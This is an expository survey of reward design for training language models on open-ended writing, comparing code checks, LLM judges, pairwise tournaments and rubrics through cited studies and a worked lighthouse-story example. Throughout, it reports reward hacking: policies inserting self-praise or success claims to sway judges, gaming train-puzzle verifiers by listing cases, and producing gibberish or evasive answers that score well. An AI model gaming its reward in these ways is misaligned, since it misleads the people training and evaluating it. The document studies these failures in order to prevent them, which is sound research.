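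RLMR is also imperfect evidence for fixed rules because its checker is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which writes a checklist for each prompt and then marks the draft against it. A fixed rule could check some of the constraints. For example, one prompt asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, with exact opening and closing sentences. The judge-only model left out the opening sentence, which a simple text search would have caught. Other constraints, such as a request to be concise, need judgement. RLMR therefore shows the value of making constraints binding, but its checker could have blind spots of its own.

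*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses checks that are rules in the strict sense. The model simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency, and the team scales the result to a maximum of 25. For some of the training data, code also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The team weights the judge's score and the code's 9:1 and calls the code an "objective anchor" against reward hacking.

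The executable check seems to carry rather little weight. If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, passing the check is worth 2.5 points, while phrases that raise the judge's score by one point on every quality are worth 4.5. Such phrases are a realistic worry because the policy learned to insert remarks like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team also told the judge to require exact matches wherever the right output was predictable, and removed everything except the prediction before judging. The team reports that training was stable, but it used all three measures together, so we can't tell from the result how much the rule contributed. Simulating a terminal also offers far more to check than writing a story does.

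### Models game fixed rules too

Persuasion can't change the result of a fixed test, but a model can still find outputs that pass it without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the general rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The basic test checks whether the model's rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one instead of finding a general rule.

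To detect this, the researchers tested each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works under the new names, but a list of the old names fails. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only with the original names, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort gave 83, and GPT-5 gave 4. Models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training gave no such answers. Some of the answers that failed after the renaming contained a list written to look like a general rule.

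These counts need some care because one small model accounts for about three quarters of the shortcuts, two of the three OLMo models with RLVR training took none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the basic test and the other with the renaming test. In the first run, the scores on the two tests separated around step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

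Something similar could easily happen in writing. A rule that requires a lighthouse keeper, a storm and a letter would pass a story that mentions all three in its last sentence.

### Are these failures easier to repair?

Defenders of rules reply that a fixed test fails the same way every time, so its designer can reproduce the failure and patch it. The renaming test, for example, is a small change that removed the incentive to list cases.

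Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried to find such faults before training. He built simple checkers with realistic bugs, generated wrong answers designed to get past them, and compared the results with those of stricter checkers. The buggy mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers because it took the first number anywhere in the text. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical check cut it to zero. For code, adding hidden tests and no longer accepting printed text as proof of success were enough.

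This supports the reply, but the test was easy. Ray planted the bugs himself, and the result of zero covers only the cases he generated. Stricter checkers can also reject good work. When he ran two existing mathematics checkers on the same 100 answers, the first accepted 10 wrong answers and the second accepted none, but the first could parse 90% of the answers and the second only 76%. The second missed no correct answers in this small test, though a narrower checker might do so elsewhere.

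A larger experiment found that a successful patch may not improve the policy much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each, which accept some wrong programs. He sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and identified those that passed these tests but failed a tougher set of about 105. This audit took little compute and predicted well where training would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. He then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with the weak tests, and again with the tough ones.

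The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained with the tough tests finished just 0.20 points ahead of the one trained with the weak tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs also stayed flat during training, whereas the gap in the train puzzles grew. A likely explanation is that listing cases works on every puzzle, while the wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes, each useful on one task. If so, the danger depends less on a rule's error rate than on whether one habit can exploit the rule across many prompts. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

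In all three studies, the researchers could repair the test because they had a better one to compare it with. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a correction for faulty rewards and tries it in simple simulated decision problems. The correction reduces hacking and increases correct answers, but it also needs a more reliable check, in which someone audits a sample of outputs and labels which are correct.

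Such a standard often exists for the parts of writing that rules can check. A designer who finds that a policy fills its citations with irrelevant papers can at least define the fault, even if fixing it requires a judge. But no repair to the word counter would rank Draft B above Draft A, because the counter already works correctly and doesn't measure the quality of the story.

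## The case for letting a judge decide each case

The quality of a story depends on how its parts fit together. A slow opening may spoil one story about a lighthouse and set up the ending of another, but a list of criteria written before either story exists has to treat both openings alike. The case for a judged reward is that a capable judge reads the finished draft and decides what matters in it, including merits and faults that nobody listed in advance.

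Some faults are hard to foresee. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties added during a creative-writing run. One, from step 10, covers dialogue in which characters trade contradictory lines that only sound profound. Few designers would think to ban this before seeing it, and no text search could find it. But the reward in that run came from a preference reward model, which is itself a kind of judge. Another penalty, from step 25, covers stories of well over 2,000 words that the model had scored above more focused ones. The argument for using a judge therefore depends on having one that reads well.

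To read work well, a judge mainly needs to avoid systematic errors, since random ones tend to cancel out. Much of the work on judged rewards is therefore about what kind of judge to use and how to ask it for a judgment.

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The simplest judge is the scalar reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give each draft a single number. It takes little compute to run because it generates no text. But it gives no reasons for its scores, so a designer who sees an 8.9 can't tell whether it reflects the plot, the prose or the length.

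A *generative judge*, or generative reward model, writes an assessment before it gives its verdict. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe one that they built at Alibaba, mainly for writing in Chinese. It reads two responses to the same prompt and follows these steps:

1. It decides what kind of request the prompt makes.
2. It writes criteria for this particular case and weights them alongside four general ones: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness.
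3. It compares the two responses on each criterion.
4. It gives each response a score out of 10.

None of the general criteria mentions style or originality, so the judge has to set its own literary standards for each pair. It sees both responses, so its standards can cover features specific to them, which a rubric written from the prompt alone can't do. But the judge can also choose criteria that favour whichever response it would have picked anyway.

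Training such a judge is easier than training a writer because the judge's answers can be checked against known preferences. Jia and colleagues selected about 10,000 writing pairs with a clear preference and rewarded the judge when it gave the preferred response the higher score. Before that, they fine-tuned it on sample assessments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude picked the first response about 60% of the time, so they showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where it chose the preferred response both times.

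### Comparing the drafts in a group

GRPO uses only the differences between drafts, so a designer can ask the judge to compare drafts directly. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. A comparison also forces the judge to choose, whereas separate scores may all be the same. Llama, for example, gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity.

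In the fullest version, the judge compares every draft with every other, and the reward is the share of comparisons that a draft wins. *ArenaRL* (2026) writes this as

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} [\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

where $G$ is the number of drafts and the bracket is 1 if draft $i$ wins and 0 if it doesn't. The number of comparisons is $G(G-1)/2$, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. *ArenaRL* calls this intractable for large groups and uses it mainly as a standard for checking cheaper schemes.

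One scheme that takes less compute is a knockout tournament. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffle the drafts and have the judge compare them in small groups. Each winner gets a point and advances to the next round. They repeat the tournament several times and add up the points. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead splits the drafts into random pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, the program drops ties, and the shortest winner gets the largest reward. Jia and colleagues compare all the drafts with one chosen at random.

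| Scheme | Verdicts per prompt | With 8 drafts | With 64 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each draft alone | $G$ | 8 | 64 |
| Random pairs, both orders | $G$ | 8 | 64 |
| One random draft as reference | $G-1$ | 7 | 63 |
| Knockout in pairs, three times | $3(G-1)$ | 21 | 189 |
| Every pair, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 2,016 |

The counts understate how much the computation differs between kinds of judge. A scalar reward model produces a number in one short pass, whereas a generative judge may write several paragraphs for every verdict and, in a comparison, has to read two drafts.

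The extra judging may be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using the same judge model throughout but changing how they turned its feedback into a reward. Before training, the model scored 32.13 on a test of such reports. When the reward was one overall score per draft, the model scored 38.60 after 600 steps but only 32.14 after 1,100. When the reward was the share of comparisons a draft won, it scored 46.25 and 50.57 at the same points. The best tournament settings scored 52.28 and 55.09, but they tried ten settings, and the scores after 600 steps ranged from 41.17 to 52.28.

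The same model also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Another remedy is to score each draft alone, criterion by criterion. One method that did this had reached 50.71 by step 1,100.

Rewarding the share of wins has two side effects. It discards the size of each difference, so three drafts in a clear order always get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, no matter how far apart they are in quality. And if there are no ties, the average reward in every group is one half, however good the drafts are. A designer therefore needs a separate test to tell whether the policy is improving, as Yang and colleagues point out.

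### Using the policy's own drafts as a reference

Jia and colleagues' method needs no outside example of good writing. For each prompt, the program picks one of the policy's drafts at random as the reference, and the generative judge compares the other drafts with it. A draft gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and the program uses these scores directly as advantages.

A single reference makes the reward noisy, since an average draft looks good beside a poor one. But if a draft would win a share $w$ of its comparisons with the rest of the group, its average reward over all possible references is $2w - 1$, so the method estimates the full comparison with less computation. When the reference is so strong or so weak that about 13 of 16 verdicts go the same way, the program discards the prompt. Jia and colleagues considered keeping a good draft from an earlier round as the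 reference, but the policy would soon have been writing better drafts than that one.

They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model this way and another with a scalar reward model and ordinary GRPO:

| Measure | Scalar reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of added explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on the team's own writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
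| Score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

"Added explanation" is text in which the model justifies or praises its own response. It made up 22% of the average response under the scalar reward and 4% under the pairwise judge, and it accounts for about 60% of the difference in length. The two tests disagree because the scalar-trained model had begun to produce gibberish, which WritingBench scored highly. The team's own test used another reward model, and they report that its judgments agreed well with people's.

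Before training, the scalar model was the more accurate judge, choosing the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs against 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Yet training with the pairwise judge seems to have produced the better writer, perhaps because that judge's errors were harder to exploit. The two runs also used different update rules, and the scalar model had learned from 200,000 pairs of all kinds, so pairwise judging alone may not explain the result.

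Self-justification became rarer but did not disappear. In a second pair of runs, which started from a model with more preparation, Jia and colleagues asked both models for a farewell card to a cat after 15 years together. The scalar-trained model wrote four versions and an analysis of the design. The other model wrote one poem but added a five-point explanation of its merits. When asked to comfort a friend after a break-up, the other model wrote only the message, while the scalar-trained model again added an analysis.

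Human readers saw less difference between these two models. On 166 prompts, they preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the scalar-trained model 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. Readers showed a clearer preference for the pairwise-trained model over the model both runs started from, by 47 to 13.

### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

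Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide stronger human evidence in *Rewarding Creativity*. They trained a model to continue stories from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. To train the judge, they used more than 4,000 pairs of continuations from which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasons, and the researchers kept about 1,400 examples in which its verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first. They then improved the judge by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several strong models agreed.

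The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. Li and colleagues used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model, with a random draft as the reference, as in *Writing-Zero*. On 300 new prompts, people preferred this model's stories 66.8% of the time and those of a model trained with the scalar reward 20.9% of the time. The two models' training also weighted the rewards differently. When the researchers kept the weighting the same and changed only the reward model, the model trained with the generative judge still won 62.7% of comparisons.

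This is good evidence that a better judge can train a better writer, but the scalar model was a weak baseline that did barely better than guessing. The test pairs may also have been easier than real training drafts because the researchers built them to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and coherence.

It is less clear whether the written reasons helped, since the generative judge also compared stories directly and the scalar model didn't. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had every judge compare stories, but some judges reasoned before choosing and others only answered A or B. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs, but the writers trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings. Those ratings came from another model, and the two kinds of judge were trained differently,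 so the result doesn't show that reasoning does harm. For now, the evidence for comparing drafts is stronger than the evidence for having the judge give reasons.

A judge trained on screenwriters' choices also passes on their taste. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, treat disagreement about creativity as a difference between people and try to predict each expert's verdicts separately. They used 48 stories, each judged by three experts on five questions. When GPT-5 was given one example of an expert's judgment, its verdicts correlated with that expert's at only 0.24. To build a reward that follows one person's taste, a designer needs enough examples of that taste.

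### How general the judge's instruction can be

A designer who relies on a judge still has to tell it what to look for. The best-known way to do this in a few sentences is Anthropic's *constitutional AI*. A language model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. A preference model learns from many such choices and then supplies the reward. Although people write the principles beforehand, this is still a judged reward because the model judges whole responses. The principles can be very broad. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which drew on public suggestions, includes "Choose the response that is most creative."

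Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared a detailed constitution with a single broad principle. The detailed constitution had four principles for each of five traits they didn't want a chatbot to express, such as a desire for power or for self-preservation. The broad principle was to do whatever was best for humanity, and they worded it in nine ways. They trained two preference models on the same prompts and responses, changing only the principles used to choose between responses.

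The detailed constitution was slightly better at detecting the traits it named. The broad principle did worst on claims to a self-identity, where it led to the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This may be because the link between such claims and the good of humanity is hard to see.

The broad principle was better at recognising ordinary harmful content, which neither constitution mentioned. With a wider range of training prompts, it beat a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm. Defenders of judges claim that a general instruction can cover cases its author didn't list, as it did here. But only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, detected the traits well using the broad principle, so a broad instruction seems to need a capable judge.

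The broad principle also failed because it didn't require answers to be useful. When Kundu and colleagues used it as the only source of reward, the policy became evasive after about 250 steps. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested consulting human experts. Evasive answers like this harm nobody, so they satisfied the principle. Adding human judgments of helpfulness to the preference model's training prevented the problem. An instruction to reward creativity could fail similarly if the policy found that incoherent stories counted as creative.

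Kundu and colleagues warn that a broad principle leaves its interpretation to the AI system, whose reading will depend on the culture and language of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws a similar lesson from their experiment, that a general principle covers more cases but may be less transparent because nobody can predict how the judge will apply it. The judge in *Writing-Zero* partly addresses this problem. Its general criteria are broad, but it writes specific criteria for each case, so a designer can at least read the standards behind a verdict.

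### Self-praise in the lighthouse drafts

Suppose a judge scores the three lighthouse drafts separately and rates Draft C too highly because of the note at its end. It gives A a 6, B a 7 and C an 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22 for A, 0 for B and +1.22 for C. Training then reinforces C most strongly, although it is the worst draft, and doesn't reinforce B, which is the best.

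Switching to comparisons would not help by itself. The same judge would prefer C to both other drafts and B to A, so the win rates would be 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, which produce exactly the same advantages.

What helps is a change to the instruction. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has a judge compare two responses using only a list of principles, and it forbids the judge to reward style, length or eloquence unless a principle asks for them. A judge of fiction has to consider style, but the designer can tell it to compare only the stories and ignore any text outside them. If the judge obeys and otherwise agrees with the ideal reader, the result reverses:

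| Draft | Score from the swayed judge | Advantage | Comparisons won when the judge ignores outside text | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1.22 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 2 of 2 | +1.22 |
| C | 8 | +1.22 | 0 of 2 | −1.22 |

Draft B is 40 words over the limit, and the designer has to tell the judge how much that matters. If the limit is binding, B loses both comparisons and A gets the +1.22. The self-praise in the note may also influence the judge, even if the designer tells it to ignore the praise. Deleting the note before judging would be safer, much as the Qwen team removed everything except the prediction.

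Neither precaution covers praise that the policy moves into the story, for example by having the keeper find a manuscript about a lighthouse and call it a masterpiece. A good judge might notice that the scene is there to flatter the story, and might mark the story down without being told to. But the instruction that rescued Draft B came from a designer who already knew about the self-praise, so in that case the judge still depended on a criterion someone had written in advance.

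## The case for written criteria graded one at a time

The instruction that rescued Draft B told the judge to ignore any text outside the story. A designer who can write that instruction can also turn it into a weighted criterion that the judge checks separately in every draft. In a criteria reward, people decide beforehand what counts and how much, and the judge answers only narrow questions, such as whether a comment follows the last line of the story.

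The case for grading criteria one at a time depends on two claims, that judges are more reliable on narrow questions than on broad ones and that fixed weights combine the answers at least as well as the judge would. The evidence is better for the first claim.

### Formulas against expert judgement

The idea that a formula can combine evidence better than an expert comes from psychology, where Paul Meehl made it famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl describe two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the information about a person and reaches a conclusion, while in the mechanical method an equation produces the conclusion from the same information. That information can include an interviewer's ratings, so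 people may still do the observing, and the formula replaces only the expert's final weighing of the evidence.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern was the same regardless of the experts' experience. A later review of 67 studies in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

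The weights may not need much care. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a formula "improper" if nobody has fitted its weights to data. It argues that formulas with equal weights could still beat experts, as long as each feature counted in the right direction. On this view, most of the benefit comes from choosing sensible features and adding them up the same way every time.

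However, nobody was training a model to score well on those formulas. A patient's test results don't shift over thousands of rounds towards whatever the formula scores highly, as a model's writing can. The formulas also predicted outcomes that researchers could later check, such as how a patient fared. A story has no such outcome, so the research can't show that adding up criteria is the right way to measure its quality.

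### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

An early use of this idea in training language models was for safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's models to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. They argued that a broad principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, leaves the judge to decide what harm is. Vague instructions caused a similar problem with human annotators. For example, some preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

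Despite the name, these are not rule rewards in the sense used here, because a language model does the checking. The method works as follows:

1. The designers break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, called propositions. One is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user for asking.
2. A judge considers each proposition separately. The program records the probability that the judge answers yes, so a response with a hint of scolding can get a value between 0 and 1.
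3. The program combines these probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to containing forbidden content.
4. It multiplies each of these values by a weight, adds them up, and adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness.

For a prompt $p$ and a response $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

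where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, $\phi_i$ is one of the probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. There are between 18 and 23 weights, depending on the kind of response the prompt calls for.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, with the ranking decided in advance. For a request that the model should refuse, one response was a perfect refusal, two had faults such as scolding, and one contained the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting program incurs a loss of

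$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better}))$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the judge's instructions.

The researchers then compared three large models, with members of the team evaluating the responses without knowing which model had written them:

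| Extra safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average that falls sharply if either percentage is low. The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused many more harmless requests. An earlier version refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the labelled data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The team had to repair the data by hand before training the model in the table. This is a fair point in favour of written criteria, because changing a criterion is much quicker than collecting new labels. The model trained on written criteria leads the model with no extra safety training by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

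Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify single features of a response more accurately than they rate the response against a long policy. But even classifying single features required a capable judge. Across four judges of increasing size, average accuracy rose from 44%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68%, 75% and then 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

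The team also tried setting the weights by hand, with equally spaced values for the five classes. In a medium-sized model, this lowered F1 only from 94.1 to 93.1, much as Dawes would have expected. But the share of refusals in the ideal style fell from 77% to 3%. Multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten brought it back up to 68%. This kept the weights in the same proportions but made them larger relative to the reward model's score. A designer who adds criteria to a judged reward therefore has to choose how much the criteria count in total, as well as relative to each other.

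Refusals are unusually easy to specify. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a high-quality essay would be harder to specify, and they suggest combining written criteria with a reward model trained on human preferences. A criterion could forbid slang, for instance, while the reward model scores the essay's coherence.

### A new rubric for each prompt

One set of propositions can cover thousands of dangerous requests because a good refusal is much the same each time. Most open-ended requests need their own criteria, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Working from a reference answer, the model listed an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

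One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over four hours. The rubric's criteria are whether the response uses the right formula, recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A judge can check these without knowing much medicine, because the rubric already contains the expertise.

If each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for an unwanted feature, the criteria reward is

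$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{wanted, met}} w_j + \sum_{\text{unwanted, avoided}} |w_j|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |w_j|}$$

A draft that has every wanted feature and no unwanted one scores 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this method *explicit aggregation*, and they weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation is a hybrid of a criteria reward and a judged reward, since people or models write the criteria beforehand but the judge combines them.

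The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method and compared the results with a model trained on a judge's overall ratings, given without a rubric. Implicit aggregation improved scores, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench favours this kind of training because it also grades with rubrics, and the researchers used the same judge model for training and testing. The multiple-choice test avoids these problems, but the gain there is much smaller.

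A further experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, helps to separate the rubric from the information it contains:

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer itself. The score was still 31.9% when a small 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge definite things to look for rather than from passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

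Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of different sizes to choose between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged copy. Rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, and the smallest judges gained the most. Rubrics also reduced the differences between policies trained with different judges.

The evidence on fixed weights is less favourable. Implicit aggregation did better overall than explicit aggregation, the opposite of what research on clinical prediction would suggest. This may be because a judge giving a single rating can allow for a criterion that a response almost meets, whereas a yes-or-no verdict can't. The four weights may also have been badly chosen. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These differences are small, but they fit Dawes's view that the choice of features matters more than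 their weights.

A rubric can also repeat a mistake in the question. One of the science prompts asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers", affect solubility. Its rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a response that pointed out the error might lose them. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model that wrote the rubric must have supplied most of the other criteria itself.

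Writing a rubric for each prompt adds to the cost of preparing the training data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Grading each criterion separately also takes more computation than giving one score. With 16 drafts and 7.5 criteria, the judge has to give 120 verdicts per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than prompt-specific ones, so designers can't easily avoid writing a rubric for each prompt.

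Criteria can reward shorter work, whereas judges often favour length. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small model trained on prompts that each had about seven expert-checked yes-or-no criteria. Its average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its responses became a third shorter. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version to keep. The task, following complicated instructions, also suits yes-or-no questions better than fiction does.

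### Criteria for style and feeling

The most ambitious system for writing is Rubicon, which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University describe in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 prompts.

Rubicon's average score on seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, and its scores on two writing tests rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing rather than how well it writes. Huang and colleagues compared Rubicon with the original model and with DeepSeek-V3, but not with a copy trained on a judge's overall verdicts. So the results show that training with rubrics can improve scores on writing tests, but not that it works better than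 training on overall verdicts.

Rubicon's criteria for style are still fairly broad. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" with calm acceptance, understated emotion and natural rhythm. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 under each of three headings, with reasons. Deciding whether emotion is understated takes much the same taste as deciding whether a story is good, so splitting the verdict does not necessarily make it easier.

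In one example from the paper, the models were asked when they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it was an AI without such experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this answer as more human and expressive. It may be, but the rubric calls for short, plain sentences without clichés, and that line doesn't seem to qualify. The trained model also presented an invented experience as its own, a fault that none of the listed criteria covers.

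Rubicon can also combine criteria in ways that a weighted sum can't. A serious failure can cancel the whole reward, and extra credit for one quality can taper off once the response has enough of it. For example, the reward drops to zero if the model opens by praising the question or praises its own response. Huang and colleagues added this rule after earlier versions of the model learned to exploit particular criteria.

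They also found that training for creativity can conflict with training to follow instructions. A copy of the model trained only on creative and empathetic tasks lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and one trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. To address this, they trained on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards, but they don't claim that this settles the problem.

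Other methods build the rubric differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes making a rubric from each prompt, along with code that checks the strict constraints. For the lighthouse story, a program would count the words and a judge would grade the rest. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes rubrics that separate required features from optional choices of style, so that different stories can earn the same score. The policy receives the rubric before it writes, so it doesn't have to infer the grading criteria.

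### What the weights decide

A short rubric for the lighthouse story might have four criteria. If the judge applies them correctly, the drafts score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the word limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has a concrete setting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ending changes what came before | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Contains a comment outside the story | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
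| **Reward** | | **5/7** | **5/7** | **3/7** |

A draft earns two points for leaving out the unwanted comment. The advantages are +0.71 for A, +0.71 for B and −1.41 for C. The rubric correctly puts C last, even if the judge tends to favor self-praise, as long as it can detect the comment. No other reward in these examples has handled the self-praise without also lowering the best story, unless the designer changed the judge's instructions.

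But A and B tie, although the ideal reader gave them 5 and 8. Draft A earns two points for its length and B earns two for its ending, so the rubric counts 40 extra words as much as the difference between a conventional ending and a striking one. If the ending were worth 3 points, B would win by 6/8 to 5/8. If the word limit were worth 3 instead, A would win by the same score. Neither weighting would be a grading mistake. With a rubric, someone has to decide how many points a good ending is worth before seeing either draft.

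This is consistent with Dawes, whose argument concerns accuracy over many cases. When good features tend to occur together, most reasonable weights produce similar rankings. The weights matter when one draft is better in one respect and worse in another, as in this group. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so these conflicts can affect training even if they are fairly rare. All three drafts meet the criterion for a concrete setting, so the advantages in this group would be the same even if that criterion were worth 100.

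Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to break ties by treating the rubric like an exam. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good drafts from bad ones. A draft of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

$$P_j = \Phi(a_j(z - b_j))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts both values from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains which criteria the draft met, after allowing for a starting assumption about how quality varies. Two drafts with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

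A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with the weighted sum, although the researchers trained each only once. Researchers can also use the method to choose which criteria are worth checking. With half the usual number of checks, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with the weighted sum and every criterion checked.

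The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues tested how well they could predict whether a draft met one criterion from its verdicts on the others. The predictions scored 66%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%, so the criteria were only loosely connected. For the lighthouse story, keeping to the limit may even conflict with writing a striking ending. A better statistical estimate wouldn't settle which of the two the designer should care about more.

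The credit for avoiding faults also lets a blank page beat Draft C. The blank page keeps to the word limit and contains no comment, so it scores 4/7. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that HealthBench's original formula subtracts points for faults and divides only by the positive weights. Under that formula, A and B score 3/5, C scores 1/5 and the blank page scores 2/5. The scores are lower, but the order and the GRPO advantages are the same. To put the blank page last, the designer has to add a criterion that only a real story can meet, or cancel the reward when there is no story.

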